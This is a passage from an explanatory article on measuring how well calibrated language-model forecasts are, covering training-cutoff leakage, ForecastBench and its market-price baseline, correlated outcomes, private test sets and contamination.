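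For models already in use, Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. They found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 when they compared it with archived forecasts by related models, but only 60 questions fell on one side of the cutoff. When they used other companies' models for comparison, they found no significant jump for any of four models, including GPT-5.5. These comparisons could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks remain possible.

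### Questions that nobody can answer yet

An evaluator can avoid all these leaks by asking about events that have not happened yet. The outcomes don't exist when the model makes its forecasts, so they cannot have influenced training, tuning, recalibration or search, and the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the training data. Unresolved questions therefore serve the same purpose as an independent test design, if they resemble the questions of interest.

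*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle, with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and software generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as economic and conflict databases.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions. The human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the humans and AI systems answering different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objects to this old baseline in *Not So Fast*. The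 institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A live tournament on Metaculus in summer 2026 also gave a close result. Ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

High scores on market questions need careful interpretation, because ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

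(1 − √(Brier score)) × 100

A constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The market version also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
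| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. A model that copies the price is also as well calibrated as the market, but it may lose that calibration on questions that have no market.

Like other scores, the index does not isolate calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured calibration separately, on market questions selected by date to exclude known outcomes. All five models were overconfident, with ECEs between 0.12 and 0.40.

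### Slow, correlated and selective

Scoring forecasts on unresolved questions takes time. New entries appear on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard after about ten days and on the main one after 50. Evaluators who want faster results can introduce a new bias by scoring each question as soon as it resolves. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening within a year, and that rate is correct. After three months, perhaps five of the events have happened. The only resolved questions are those five, all with the answer "yes", so the calibrated 20% forecasts look far too low. To avoid this bias, the evaluator has to wait until the year ends, when the "no" answers are also known.

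Outcomes are also correlated, because one election or recession can decide many questions. If the errors on 500 questions have an average correlation of 0.02, the mean error is as precise as it would be with 46 independent questions.

Correlation between questions also rewards overconfidence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an election with even odds decides every question. An honest forecaster answers 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who treats one party's win as certain scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. But if two models are certain of different winners, one of them will beat the honest forecaster and top the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with new starting dates, so that one event cannot decide all the results.

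Finally, a benchmark measures calibration only on its own mix of questions. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, about half of the questions came from a single database of armed conflict. According to Dominus, half of the market questions now have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A model can be calibrated on this mix and still be overconfident on the medical or legal questions its users ask.

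### Private test sets and newly written questions

Many questions people ask language models already have answers, so evaluators can't test models on them by waiting for events. One option is to keep the test questions secret. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, which has a private test set for detecting overfitting. If the organisers choose the private questions at random from the same pool as the public ones, they can compare calibration on the two sets, and a clear difference indicates contamination or tuning to the public questions. However, with 500 private questions, the standard error of accuracy is about two percentage points, so small effects will go unnoticed.

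A private test set also depends on trust. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions to those servers to test it. Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and developers can use every score the organisers release to tune their models.

Newly written questions can be inspected and are initially absent from training data. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for *GRACE* whose clues gradually get easier, and tested them in live contests between people and models. The models were more accurate, but the people were generally better calibrated. Once the questions are public, though, later models can train on them. *Infini-gram mini* found that new benchmarks gradually appear in recent text collections.

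Benchmark authors can also bias a calibration check by writing questions to make current models fail. Suppose a calibrated model is 80% confident in each answer and right 80% of the time. If the authors keep only the questions it gets wrong, its measured accuracy is zero and it looks overconfident by 80 percentage points.
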